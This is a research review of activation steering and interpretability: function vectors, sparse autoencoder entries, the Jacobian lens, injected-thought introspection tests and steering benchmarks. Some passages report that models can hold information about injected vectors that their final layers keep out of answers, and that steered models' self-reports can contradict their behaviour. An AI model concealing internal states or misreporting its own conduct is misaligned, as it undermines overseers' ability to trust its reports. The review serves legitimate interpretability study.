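When Todd and colleagues decoded the function vectors with the unembedding matrix, they often found words of the right kind, such as capital cities for a task that names capitals. But the vectors they rebuilt from only the top decoded words did not work. So the original vectors must contain something else that matters, such as an instruction to look up the capital of the country in the prompt.

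Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, repeated the decoding on 12 tasks and six newer Llama, Gemma and Mistral models. Each function vector was the difference between the mean activations on prompts with and without worked examples. Even vectors that gave over 90 per cent accuracy decoded to incoherent lists of tokens. The vectors worked best when added at layers 2 to 8, while the answers could be decoded with the logit lens only from about layer 28.

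This seems to conflict with Billa's finding that steering works where the logit lens can already decode the answer. The tasks probably explain much of the difference. Billa's vectors pushed towards one fixed token, while a function vector's target depends on the input, and later layers have to compute it.

Nadaf also found that steering worked in 10 of the 72 combinations of task and model where the logit lens failed at every layer of the unsteered model, while the reverse happened in only 3. These cases are less convincing than the incoherent token lists, because the two tests measured different things. Steering succeeded if the right answer appeared anywhere in the next few tokens (usually five), while the logit lens succeeded only if the right answer ranked among the top ten candidates for the next token. An answer that began with a quotation mark could pass the first test and fail the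 second.

A simplified tuned lens closed almost none of these gaps. Nadaf concludes that a change of coordinates between layers can't explain them. But this lens could only rescale and shift each entry of the activation separately, so it would miss a direction that had rotated. A small neural network trained to read the answers succeeded in 5 of the 10 cases, so in those cases the information was present in some other form.

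### Dictionary entries that detect and entries that act

*Steering LLMs?* (2026) describes a sparse autoencoder's encoder as the detecting part and its decoder as the generating part. Choosing an entry by the texts that activate it tests only the encoder, while steering uses the decoder. An entry that detects bridges well may therefore fail to make a model write about them.

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) measured the two roles separately in Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They applied the logit lens to each entry's decoder direction and kept the top 20 tokens. The input score is the share of the entry's most strongly activating tokens that are also on this list. For the output score, they strongly amplified the entry on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and measured how much the probability of the list's top token rose, with a small adjustment for that token's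 rank.

Few entries had both a high input score and a high output score. In the first half of the network, entries tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed. One entry at layer 8 of the smaller model detected the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82. Amplifying it strongly made the model write "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary". An entry for "hair" at layer 22 had an output score of 0.81, and steering with it produced a readable sentence about a girl's messy hair.

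The "primary" entry fits Elhage and colleagues' distinction between the current token and the next one. Its direction seems to represent "primary" as the current word, so strengthening it promotes the words that usually follow "primary". Entries with high scores for both roles often behaved the same way. For example, amplifying an entry whose top token was "contact" made the model write "lenses".

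Selecting entries by output score improved steering. When only entries with an output score of at least 0.1 were used, the 9B model's average score on AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, rose from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31. Prompting scored higher, at about 1.07. Arad and colleagues describe a two- to threefold improvement, but their baseline is the benchmark's original results, which were lower than their own results without selection. The average with selection also seems to leave out every concept whose entry scored below 0.1, while the other methods had to steer towards all the concepts.

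The output score is also higher for entries that raise the tokens in their own logit-lens list, so the method is good at finding entries that act rather like a logit bias. An entry that works through later layers without promoting those tokens straight away would score low, and the method may reject it even if it steers well. Middle-layer entries scored low in both roles, yet vectors made in the middle layers steer well in other studies, and Anthropic's Golden Gate Bridge entry came from a middle layer.

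More recent work confirms that finding an entry and steering with it are separate problems. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) compared the coefficients used to select entries with the measured effect of steering with them. The coefficients were typically about 130 to 400 times as large as the effect. Depending on the test, they also had the wrong sign for 21 to 50 per cent of the pairs, meaning that strengthening the entry made the answer less likely when the coefficient predicted it would become more likely, or vice versa. A measure based on attribution predicted the direction of the effect for all 380 selected pairs, even when the steering was several times stronger.

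## What the Jacobian lens and self-reports show about concepts held but not said

The output score that Arad and colleagues used measures only whether tokens become more likely at the next step. A concept can also affect what the model writes several words later, or change an answer without appearing in it. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic developed the Jacobian lens to find vectors for such concepts, and described it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). They tested it mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025.

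### How the lens works

Take one text and change the activation at layer l and position t by a tiny amount. The change passes up through the remaining layers, and attention carries it to later positions, so the final activation shifts at t and at every position after it. The rates of these shifts make up the Jacobian. Because it depends on the text, the team averages it:

J_l = the average of ∂h_(L,t') / ∂h_(l,t) over all t, all t' ≥ t, and 1,000 prompts

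Here h_(l,t) is the activation at layer l and position t, and L is the final layer. (For Sonnet 4.5 they stopped at the next-to-last layer, because the last one sometimes added noise.) The prompts were 128 tokens long and resembled ordinary training text. This gives one matrix per layer, which stands in for all the layers above. To read an activation, the lens computes

W_U · Norm(J_l h_l)

and ranks the tokens by score. If J_l is the identity matrix, this is the logit lens.

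The lens vectors at layer l are the rows of W_U J_l. The row for "bridge" at layer 20 is the direction that most raises the logit of "bridge", at the same position or a later one, on average over many texts. J_l differs between layers, so each word has a different direction at each layer, whereas the logit lens uses the same direction at every layer.

The one-neuron toy model from the discussion of the mathematics illustrates the effect of averaging the Jacobian over texts. Token B's row was (0,2), and the neuron added (0,2) times the amount by which h_1 + h_2 exceeded 1.5. While the neuron is off, the Jacobian is the identity matrix. While it is on, the Jacobian has the rows (1,0) and (2,3). If the neuron is on in half of all texts, the average has the rows (1,0) and (1,2), and the lens vector for B is (2,4). This vector reflects that a larger h_1 often promotes B, which the logit lens misses.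 But the lens vector's value of 2 for h_1 matches neither kind of text, since one extra unit of h_1 adds 0 to B's logit when the neuron is off and 4 when it is on.

Researchers can add a lens vector like any other steering vector. Many of the experiments instead use a swap, which exchanges the amounts of two lens vectors in an activation and leaves the rest unchanged. If the vectors for "soccer" and "rugby" were (1,0,0) and (0,1,0), a swap would turn the activation (4,1,7) into (1,4,7). When the team asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it, the answer was soccer. When they swapped the amounts of the soccer and rugby vectors at every position, the answer changed to rugby.

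The lens uses the same vector to read a concept and to write it, but Park and colleagues showed that reading and writing usually require different directions at the output. Lens vectors may therefore be better for reading than for steering.

### Three bands of layers

Gurnee and colleagues number the layers by depth, from 0 to 100 per cent. In Sonnet 4.5, the lens produces little that makes sense in the first third of the layers. From about 38 to 92 per cent, the top tokens name concepts that persist across nearby positions, and some of these words appear in neither the prompt nor the model's output. In the last few layers, the lens shows the token the model is about to write.

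In one test, the model copied the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while following an instruction to concentrate on citrus fruits. At the fragment "ook" in "crookedly", the lens's top token was "orange" across a range of layers, then "edly", the next piece of the sentence, in the final layers. When the instruction was to work out 3² − 2 while copying, the lens showed "nine" and then, at later layers, "seven". The model did not write "orange", "nine" or "seven". A logit bias acts after the last band of layers, whereas a steering vector added halfway up acts alongside concepts that the model is still using.

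The first band may look empty only because the lens is faulty there, since a linear average is probably least accurate for the layers furthest from the output. But a test that doesn't use the lens also found a change at about 38 per cent depth. The researchers replaced the embedding of a country's name with a mixture of two countries' embeddings, in sentences such as one about a sister who wants to visit the country. In early layers, the activation at that token changed roughly in proportion to the mixture. From about 38 per cent onwards, it stayed close to the activation for one country or the other, and switched sharply between them as the mixture changed. This suggests that the change at that depth isn't just an artefact of the lens, though earlier layers may still hold concepts that the lens can't read.

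The lens vectors also show how much a word's direction changes across the layers. Averaged over the vocabulary, the cosine between a word's lens vector and its row in the unembedding matrix is near zero in the first third of the network, climbs to about 0.7 by 58 per cent of depth, and approaches 1 in the last layers. A cosine of 0.7 is an angle of about 46 degrees, so halfway through the network the output direction for "bridge" would differ considerably from its lens vector. The near-zero cosines in the first third are weaker evidence of this change, because the lens vectors there occupy few dimensions and give mostly noise.

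On six sets of prompts with a known hidden concept, the Jacobian lens found the concept more reliably than the logit lens, though the gap was modest on two. The tuned lens did worst because it tends to show the eventual output instead. On multi-step questions, removing the hidden concept's Jacobian-lens vector changed the output about twice as much as removing its logit-lens vector.

### Injecting "lightning"

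In one experiment that bears directly on logit bias, the researchers told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations and asked it to report anything it detected. They added the lens vector for "lightning" at the tokens of the user's message. The model did not say "lightning" until the point in its reply where it named the thought. In tests with 100 concepts, it named the injected one in most trials.

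A logit bias at the same tokens would have had no effect, because the model wasn't generating any words there. The vector could affect the reply only through attention. When the researchers switched off the 1 per cent of heads in the middle band whose weights copy lens vectors most strongly and faithfully, the reporting rate fell from 54 to 9 per cent. Switching off the same number of random heads didn't lower it.

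The timing of the word is weaker evidence than it looks. A lens vector is defined by its effect of raising a word's logit at the current and later positions, and even a fixed logit bias mostly has an effect where the word already fits. Almost any noun fits where the reply is about to name a thought. Suppose "lightning" has a probability of 0.5 per cent at that position and 0.0001 per cent at the others. A bias of +6 throughout the reply would raise the probability to 67 per cent at that position and to only 0.04 per cent at the others. The model would then say "lightning" at the right moment and almost never elsewhere, as it did in the experiment.

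### Changing an answer without naming the concept

Concepts that the model needs but isn't about to say make a better test. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to work out that the animal is a spider, and the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers. Replacing "spider" with "ant" changed the top answer from 8 to 6. A logit bias towards "ant" would only have made the model more likely to say "ant". Across 50 questions of this type, swapping the concept made the answer that matched the new concept the most likely one in 70 per cent of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54 per cent on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

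Swapping the hidden concepts, here the animals, took effect about 17 per cent earlier than swapping the answers. If the animal swap worked by promoting the answer directly, because the "ant" vector contains a little of "6", both swaps should have worked at the same depth.

Arithmetic is an even clearer case. Sonnet 4.5 completes "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" with 49, with 21 and 42 as intermediate results. When researchers replaced the 42 with 63, the top answer became 70, which is 63 + 7. When they replaced the 21 with 63, the top answer became 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. The later layers did different sums with the same inserted number. A fixed bias towards the token "63" could not produce either answer.

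In Opus 4.5, these numbers reach the top of the readout at different depths: 21 at about 71 per cent, 42 at about 79 per cent, and 49 only in the final layers. The team checked this with a layer sweep that used differences of means instead of lens vectors. Replacing 21 changed the answer only near 71 per cent of depth, and replacing 42 only near 79 per cent. This may partly explain why the best steering layer varies so much between concepts, since a vector added too early may be overwritten when the model computes the concept itself.

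The swaps often fail, however. In another test, the researchers applied the same swap to several questions about one thing. Replacing France with China, for example, should change the capital to Beijing, the language to Chinese and the continent to Asia. At normal strength, the swaps worked in 76 of 192 trials across countries, months, animals and number words, including 42 of the 48 trials with countries and none of the 48 with number words. At double strength, they worked in 101 of the 192. Failures were most common where the original concept's lens vector had been weak before the swap. The model may store those concepts along directions that don't match any single word.

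### The word-linked part of a concept vector

Lens vectors lead to words by construction, so Gurnee and colleagues also tested ordinary concept vectors. They computed each one as a difference of means, taking the activation just before the model's reply to "Tell me about [concept]" and subtracting the average for 100 other concepts. They then approximated each vector with a positively weighted sum of 16 lens vectors. This word-linked part accounted for only 6 to 7 per cent of the vector's variance.

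They rescaled the two parts to the same size and used each one for swaps, first in the task of thinking of an item and naming it. They did the same for the hidden concepts in 90 questions like the one about the spider, where the word-linked part held 10 to 15 per cent of the variance. The success rates, in per cent, were:

| Vectors used in the swap | Naming an item: new item in the top five | Hidden concept: new answer on top |
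|---|---|---|
| Pure lens vectors | 88 | 60 |
| Word-linked part | 59 | 61 |
| The rest | 5 | 28 |
| The rest, with the word-linked part held at its normal value | 0 | 6 |

The table compares the two parts after rescaling them to equal length, so it doesn't show how much each contributes when someone adds the whole vector. In ordinary steering, the part with 6.5 per cent of the squared length would be only a little over a quarter as long as the rest. The injected-thought test helps address this difference, because the rest produced few reports in that test even at strengths several times higher.

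The word-linked part therefore seems to account for nearly all of the effect when the model has to name the concept. This result is partly circular, since the researchers chose that part for its effect on words. The column on hidden concepts is better evidence, because there the model says something else. The other part had a real effect in that column, but most of the effect disappeared when the researchers kept the other part from changing the word-linked part. Later layers presumably turn some of the other part into a word-linked form before using it.

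### What the word-linked part leaves alone

Some behaviour doesn't seem to need the word-linked part. When the model continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke the line in about the right place, although the lens showed no numbers. Swapping every number in the forties for one in the sixties didn't move the break. When the researchers asked how long the line was, the model answered 46, and the same swap changed the answer to 65. The model evidently tracks the length in one form to lay out text and converts it to another to report it.

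A test with languages had a similar result. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the question that followed. The model then identified the passage as French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. This evidence is weaker, because the swap covered only the question and the model could still attend to the Spanish text.

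Akar's vector for German changed the language a model answered in. The vector was a difference of means, so it also contained anything outside the part linked to words. A lens vector for "German" might instead make the model talk *about* German. If so, choosing a steering vector by the words it promotes could miss the part that changes behaviour.

### One word at two depths

The effect of a lens vector also depends on where in the middle band it acts. The researchers wrote sentences that imply something without naming it, such as one about croissants, the Louvre and an iron tower. They asked the model to name either the country or a different one. Then they removed the lens vector for France, either at 75 to 92 per cent of depth or at 38 to 54 per cent, and did the same for 62 other items.

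Removing the "France" vector at the later layers made the model less likely to output "France", whether it was told to name the country or avoid naming it, as a negative logit bias would. Removing the vector at the earlier layers had little effect when the model was told to name France, but made it output "France" about five times as often when told to avoid it. Removing the vector of another item from the same category had a clearly smaller effect. The model seems to need the earlier vector to identify what to avoid and the later one to output the word. Suppressing a concept can therefore make its name more likely, which a negative logit bias on that name never does at the step where it applies.

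### Limits and tests on open models

The lens can only show concepts whose name is a single token, so it shows "blackmail" as "black" and "photosynthesis" as "phot". Gurnee and colleagues also tried a variant that averages activations from many passages just before a given word would appear. It worked for words of up to four tokens, while the Jacobian lens got much worse for longer words. But the variant is closer to a difference of means, and it sometimes showed the final answer too early.

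The lens also produces an unordered list of tokens, which may include "spider", "legs" and "eight" without showing how the model relates them. At some positions the top tokens make no sense. Because the lens is defined in terms of the model's output, it is bound to favour concepts that the model tends to put into words. In the middle band, lens vectors explained at most 10 per cent of the variance in activations beyond what random directions explained. A concept that shapes the text without leading the model to name it could easily be in the remainder.

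Outside researchers Anthropic invited to review the work reproduced several of the results on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B, with a lens made from only 25 prompts. On some of their prompts, swapping the answers worked about as well as swapping the hidden concepts, which makes the check for a concealed answer less convincing there. Qwen's vocabulary includes some whole Chinese phrases as single tokens, and on ambiguous sentences its lens showed phrases meaning "what does it mean". A model without such tokens might hold the same concept but have no lens vector to reveal it. The reviewers considered the lens good for generating hypotheses but less useful for confirming them. In a separate test on Qwen2.5-7B, the lens scored 0.746 at detecting when a model had silently followed a hint. A simple method based on word frequencies scored 0.690, and the gap was smaller than the margin the tester had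 set in advance.

### Asking a model whether it notices a vector

The lightning experiment adapted a test from Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), which studied whether models can report on their own internal states. Lindsey added a vector for a known concept to a model's activations and asked the model about its state. The models sometimes noticed the injection and named the concept correctly. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, succeeding in about 20 per cent of trials with almost no false alarms, according to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026). Lindsey stresses that the ability is "highly unreliable and context-dependent".

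Adding a vector for bread near the top of the network makes the word "bread" more likely, as a logit bias would. This effect makes it easier to explain why a model names the concept than why it says "yes, I detect something", because a bread vector has no obvious connection with "yes".

*Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (2025) argues that steering can make affirmative answers more likely in general, which would look like detection of an injected thought on yes-or-no questions. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* describes an example from Godet (2025), in which injecting a vector into the 22-billion-parameter Mistral shifted the logits towards "yes" by a similar amount whether the question was about an injected thought or about whether 1 + 1 = 3. Godet also found above-chance detection in a task without a yes-or-no answer, so the shift can't explain all of the detection.

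A low rate of false alarms doesn't answer this objection, because the shift towards "yes" occurs only when a steering vector is added. The control has to compare the logits, as Godet did, and not just the answers. A steered model can still answer "no" to absurd questions despite the same shift in logits, because the shift hardly raises a probability that starts near zero.

### Tests of the "yes" explanation

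*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* tests the objection on the open model Gemma 3 27B. The researchers added vectors for 500 concepts at layer 37 of 62, and the model reported an injection in 39 per cent of trials, with no false alarms. They then took pairs of concepts that the model usually detected and injected the difference between the two vectors, followed by its reverse. If detection came from a single direction that promotes "yes", the model could detect at most one of the two, because the other would promote "no". It detected both for 23.3 per cent of these pairs, compared with 3.2 per cent of pairs of concepts that it usually missed.

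In a second test, the researchers took the average difference between the vectors that the model detected and those it missed. When they replaced each detected vector's component along this direction with that of a missed vector, detection fell from 66.1 to 39.0 per cent. When they kept that component and swapped the rest of the vector instead, detection fell to 44.4 per cent. Detection therefore depends heavily on this direction, but also on the rest of the vector.

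The paper also traces part of the mechanism. It identifies "gates", features in later layers, particularly in the MLP at layer 45, that promote the answer "No" and are most active without steering. Injecting a vector makes many of them less active, whichever way the vector points. When the researchers reset the gates in steered runs to their unsteered values, detection fell from 39.5 to 10.1 per cent. To test naming separately, they started the reply with a claim to have detected a thought and let the model name the concept. Resetting the gates reduced correct naming only from 57.7 to 46.2 per cent.

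Detection peaked when the vector was added at the middle layers, while naming kept improving towards the late ones. This fits the idea that late steering acts much like a logit bias for the concept's word, and that detection needs more layers to compute a response to the vector.

These results are good evidence against a simple linear push towards "yes", but weaker evidence against a push that any large disturbance could cause. Many of the gates are associated with negative answers to questions in general, so making them less active might also shift the answers to unrelated questions, as in Godet's test.

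### Holding back a report

Training affects whether models report what they detect. The base version of Gemma, before any training as an assistant, claimed to detect a thought about 40 per cent of the time, whether or not there was one. In another open model, OLMo, false alarms stopped only after training on preferred and rejected answers. This training may also teach models to deny having thoughts. When the researchers removed Gemma's refusal direction and steered at a lower strength, detection rose from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent, and false alarms rose from zero to 7.3 per cent.

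The same paper describes work by Pearson-Vogel and colleagues (2026) on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen. They added the vector only during the first part of a conversation, so any later report had to rely on the stored keys and values. The model rarely reported an injection, but the logit lens picked up signs of detection at intermediate layers. Detection rose from 0.3 to 39.9 per cent when the prompt included accurate information about how introspection might work. The model apparently held information about the vector that its last layers kept out of the answer.

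Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, trained seven open models to detect injected vectors. Before this training, the models detected at most about 8 per cent. After it, the best model detected 95.5 per cent of vectors for new concepts and named 71.2 per cent correctly, with no false alarms on unsteered prompts. The trained Gemma 2 9B correctly rejected 94 per cent of random vectors of the same length. It also missed most vectors whose directions were very different from those in its training, so it had not learned to notice every disturbance.

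They also followed the injected vectors through that model. At layer 28, where they injected the vectors, the resulting shifts had a cosine of about 0.2 with a shared "detection" direction. By layer 41 the cosine was about 0.75. A single linear map, plus a constant, predicted the shift at layer 41 from the original vector. Adding this predicted shift at layer 41 gave almost the same probability of reporting an injection as ordinary steering (0.503 against 0.502), while adding the original vector there gave 0.326. The report therefore depended on how the layers in between changed the vector, not on the vector's direct effect on the output.

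Detecting the vector didn't protect the models from it. On 150 factual questions, steering toward a wrong answer succeeded 4 to 25 percentage points more often on the trained models than on the originals, partly because the trained models stayed fluent under strong steering. Their success at detection shows that a network can compute such a report, but it is weak evidence that untrained models do, because these models learned detection from examples.

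### Whether detection is introspection

Even a model that reliably detects injections might only be noticing something odd. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, point out that "someone changed my activations" and "my state is unusual" are true in exactly the same trials of Lindsey's experiment. They added a "gaslight" condition that pushes the model towards a concept through the prompt instead of an added vector. Four open models often mistook this for an injection, even when instructed to distinguish the two.

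This is a strong objection to calling the ability introspection, at least in those models. It matters less for the comparison with logit bias, because a model that detects an odd state, for whatever reason, still computes its response from the vector and the rest of the text, and that response can be a word unrelated to the injected concept. Singh and colleagues could not test the Claude models from Lindsey's study because outsiders cannot access the models' activations.

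In *LLM Introspection* (4 December 2026), Shiller reviewed a year of this research and repeated the existing experiments on a wide range of models. He calls the results "fairly messy" and finds that other factors can account for much of the apparent introspection in open models. He does not rule out that the strongest closed models are different, but argues that the researchers who can test them now have to show it.

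## What behavioural tests show about the reliability of steering

Most steering results are averages over many prompts, which can hide many failures. A vector that makes a model more honest on two questions and less honest on a third can still have a positive average effect. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) looked at individual inputs and found that steering was unreliable for many behaviours and often had the opposite of the intended effect. Vectors could also stop working when the prompt changed. This is a problem because, as they point out, people need steering for behaviour that a model doesn't normally produce.

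### How often steering goes the wrong way

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, ran similar tests on the chat version of Llama 2 7B, a model from 2023. They used 36 sets of multiple-choice questions, each about one trait or attitude. Every question has an answer that shows the behaviour, y⁺, and one that doesn't, y⁻. The effect of steering on question x is

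Δ(x) = [z(y⁺) − z(y⁻)] with steering − [z(y⁺) − z(y⁻)] without steering

where z is the logit of the answer's token. If Δ is positive, steering made the wanted answer more likely relative to the other one.

For each set, they made difference-of-means vectors at layer 13 from 250 questions and tested them on 500 others. They tried seven types of prompt, which differed in whether the answer was already filled in, whether an instruction came first and whether the prompt included five worked examples. All seven had a positive average effect, and none was clearly the best. But the effect varied a lot between questions. Δ was negative for about a third of them overall, and the share ranged from 3 to 50 per cent across individual sets.

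A vector with no systematic effect would also push the model away from the wanted answer about 50 per cent of the time. So would a fixed logit bias on "Yes" if "Yes" was the wanted answer to half the questions. Tan and colleagues found that real steering vectors have biases of this kind, and that their effects depend partly on which token or position stands for the wanted answer. A negative Δ may not visibly change the model's answers, though. If steering lowers the chance of the wanted answer from 90 to 88 per cent, the model will nearly always answer as before.

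Vectors made from the same questions with different prompts had cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86, yet they worked about equally well and tended to fail on the same datasets. Whether steering works therefore seems to depend more on the behaviour than on the prompt. Ye and colleagues, by contrast, found that the source text matters a great deal, but their models wrote whole answers. The source text may matter less when a model only chooses between two tokens.

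### Two signs that a behaviour can be steered

Braun and colleagues found two measurements on the training questions that predict how well a steering vector will work. One is how closely it agrees in direction with the difference vectors averaged to make it. Vectors with higher agreement had larger effects and fewer reversals. For example, the difference vectors (3,1) and (3,−1) from one set of questions average to (3,0), and (1,3) and (1,−3) from another set average to (1,0). Both averages point the same way, but each difference vector has a cosine of 0.95 with its average in the first set and only 0.32 in the second. In the second set, the steering direction accounts for just a tenth of each difference vector's squared length, and the rest varies from question to question. Robertson and colleagues used a similar measure to choose layers.

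The other measurement is how well the two groups of activations separate along the steering vector. The usual index is

d' = (μ⁺ − μ⁻) / √[(σ⁺² + σ⁻²) / 2]

where μ⁺ and μ⁻ are the groups' average positions along the vector and σ⁺ and σ⁻ are their standard deviations. If the averages are 1 and −1 and both standard deviations are 0.5, d' is 4 and the groups hardly overlap. If the standard deviations are 2, d' is 1, and a cut-off halfway between the averages puts about 31 per cent of the activations on the wrong side.

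The two measurements correlate, so they are not independent evidence. In his thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) concludes that a single direction is too simple to capture behaviours that models often represent nonlinearly. He may be right, but agreement could also be low because a set of questions mixes several behaviours under one name, or because the model does not represent the behaviour at all. The evidence also comes from only one model and only multiple-choice questions.

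In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for LLM Steering*, Gao (2026) tries to explain why the same vector works on one input and fails on another. In this account, a concept has a central axis and a plane at right angles to it. An input would respond well to steering if its activation lies in a "sensitive sector" of that plane, and poorly otherwise. A correct vector could therefore fail because of the rest of the activation.

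### Steering against prompting

According to *SteeringControl* (2025), studies of steering differ in their datasets, in how they make vectors and even in how they define the target behaviour. That makes their scores hard to compare. *AxBench* (2025) put many methods through one test on Gemma 2 2B and 9B. It has 500 concepts for each of two layers per model, taken from the labels of sparse autoencoder entries. Each concept comes with 144 example answers, half of which contain it. A method then has to work the concept into answers to ordinary instructions, such as mentioning apple trees in a reply about something else. A language model rates concept, relevance and fluency from 0 to 2 and combines them by the harmonic mean that Scherbakov and colleagues also used. The average scores were:

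| Method | Score out of 2 |
|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (fine-tuning of activations) | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning (2B model only) | 0.676 |
| LoRA | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (one trained direction) | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.165 |

Difference of means steered poorly here, although it was the best method at detecting the same concepts, with an AUROC of about 0.94. The autoencoders also scored low, even though the concepts came from their own labels. Those labels describe the text that activates an entry, and Arad and colleagues showed that amplifying the entry can have a quite different effect.

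*Steering LLMs?* reports much better results for autoencoders after matching entries to the tags that users put on Stack Exchange posts, filtering them by Arad's output score and tuning the strength separately for each entry. The autoencoder results came close to the benchmark's LoRA score, though the comparison is loose because the concepts were different, and they stayed below prompting. The paper also argues that prompting has an unfair advantage because the models were trained to follow instructions. That objection is fair when the scores are used to judge the methods themselves, but it doesn't help someone who has to choose one.

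The benchmark's scores can also fail to reflect damage to the text. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) rescored several steering methods with a minimum rating for both fluency and relevance. Once that minimum passed 1.2 out of 2, scores fell sharply, and the methods with the strongest steering effects lost the most.

Better training has closed part of the gap with prompting. Ordinary gradient training only makes the wanted answer more likely. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, instead compare the wanted answer y_c with a normal answer y to the same instruction x. Their method, RePS, increases

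Δ⁺ = (β / |y_c|) log p(y_c | x, with v added) − (1 / |y|) log p(y | x, with v added)

where |y| is the number of tokens in the answer and β is larger when the unsteered model finds the wanted answer unlikely. A second term rewards the normal answer when the activation's component along v is removed. On four Gemma models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, RePS beat earlier ways of training vectors and substantially narrowed the gap.

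*On representation steering* (Wu, 2025) says that steering methods still lag behind prompting on the benchmark. Wu also rejects the common argument that steering takes less computation, because a prompt of a few hundred tokens adds well under 1 per cent to the computation once a conversation runs to a few thousand tokens. The case for steering is stronger when the aim is to suppress a concept. Vectors trained with RePS held up against attacks that got past written instructions, presumably because a user's message can override an instruction but can't remove a vector.

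None of the methods in the table adjusts the logits directly, but a logit bias that takes context into account, such as SWAI, might well score respectably, because many of the concepts are close to word lists ("terms related to apple trees"). A high score on this benchmark is good evidence that a method can insert a topic into an answer, but much weaker evidence that it can change a model's decisions.

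### Words or conduct

If a vector makes a model call itself a thrill-seeker, the model may also take more risks, or it may only be more likely to use those words. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* by steering what models say about risk and what they choose.

The team tested four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. To measure behaviour, they had the models play two games in which going further brings more reward but also more risk of loss. In one, the model chose how many cards to turn over, and in the other, how many times to pump up a balloon. To measure self-report, they had the models fill in DOSPERT, a questionnaire about willingness to take risks, and BFI-44, a general personality questionnaire. They added each vector to the same layers at the same strength in both settings.

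They made vectors in nine ways, which fall into four groups. For each vector, they measured the difference between adding and subtracting it, and divided by the standard deviation of the same measure for random directions. Effects below 3.5 on this scale didn't count. The medians were:

| Source of the vector | Behaviour | Self-report |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions for the game | 6.2 | 33.4 (DOSPERT), 6.9 (BFI-44) |
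| The model's own choices in the game | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Descriptions of a risk-taker | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Broad personality profiles | 0.4 | 8.9 |

Steering vectors made from descriptions and profiles changed self-report in 31 of 40 combinations of method, model and questionnaire, but changed behaviour in none of the 40 combinations of method, model and game. Stronger steering didn't help.

The researchers built vectors by comparing situations in which the model chose to turn over many cards with situations in which it chose to turn over few. These vectors changed behaviour in every case, but kept only 7 per cent of their effect on the other game. They therefore seem to affect how the model plays a particular game more than its risk-taking in general.

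Only the instructions seemed to affect both outputs. But one of them was to "Flip as many cards as possible", so the vector might represent *many* rather than risk. The riskier choice in both games is the larger number, so a vector or logit bias that promotes larger numbers would make the model appear to seek risk.

To test for such shortcuts, Kocielnik and colleagues built twelve directions for things other than risk, including quantities, the wording of the tasks, the answer format and agreement with the questionnaire items. They turned these into perpendicular unit vectors q_1 to q_12 that span the same space, and removed them from each steering vector:

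v' = v − Σ_i (v · q_i) q_i

They then steered with v'. Vectors made from instructions kept 32 per cent of their effect on behaviour, and the remaining effect was not clearly larger than that of random directions at any strength. Most of the loss came from removing the quantity directions. Vectors made from the model's own choices kept 74 per cent of their effect on behaviour. All the groups of vectors that changed self-report kept about two thirds of their effect on it.

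This test is a good way to expose a vector that only makes certain words more likely, but it can be too strict. Taking more risk in these games means choosing a larger number, so removing quantities may also remove part of the real effect on risk-taking, as the researchers acknowledge. The test can also be too lenient, because a vector may rely on a shortcut that isn't among the twelve. It measures behaviour as the probabilities of answer tokens in a single decision, which is limited evidence of how a model would act over a long task.

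The directions for self-report and for behaviour were nearly perpendicular, and the behaviour vectors kept 92 to 97 per cent of their effect after the team removed everything that lay along the self-report vectors. The two groups of behaviour vectors also kept about 92 per cent of their effect when the team removed each group's directions from the other group's vectors, but only 61 and 40 per cent when it removed those directions from the model's activations at every layer. Vectors that are nearly perpendicular where they are injected can therefore depend on some of the same later computation, much as the vectors trained on mathematics became more alike near the output.

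The researchers also combined a behaviour vector B with a self-report vector S:

v = (1 − β)B + sβS

Here β sets the balance between the two, s is +1 or −1, and they rescaled the result before adding it. Behaviour and self-report moved together in 91 per cent of cases with s = +1, and in opposite directions in 77 per cent with s = −1. A model can therefore describe itself as cautious while it turns over more cards, so asking a steered model about its attitudes is a poor way to check what the steering did.

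### One direction, four tasks

If adding vectors B and S produces both of their effects, they behave as Olah's "Composition as Addition" predicts. The vectors that Hewitt trained show that vectors don't always behave this way. One vector, v, steers for four tasks at four strengths, and two others, v_1 and v_2, steer for an unrelated third task when added together.

A few neurons are enough to make a strength selective. Take three that respond to the strength α and combine them as

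b(α) = max(0, α − 1) − 2·max(0, α − 2) + max(0, α − 3)

This is zero up to a strength of 1, rises to 1 at a strength of 2, and returns to zero at 3, where it stays. Four such groups, each covering its own range, could switch on four tasks in turn. A real model has a very large number of neurons above the steered layer, and training can adjust thousands of entries in v to find useful combinations of those neurons, so it isn't very surprising that such a vector exists. It is more interesting that Hewitt found one in common language models with common steering goals. Earlier counterexamples mostly came from less familiar networks or were mild, such as the circle for the days of the week, which a linear readout can still decode.

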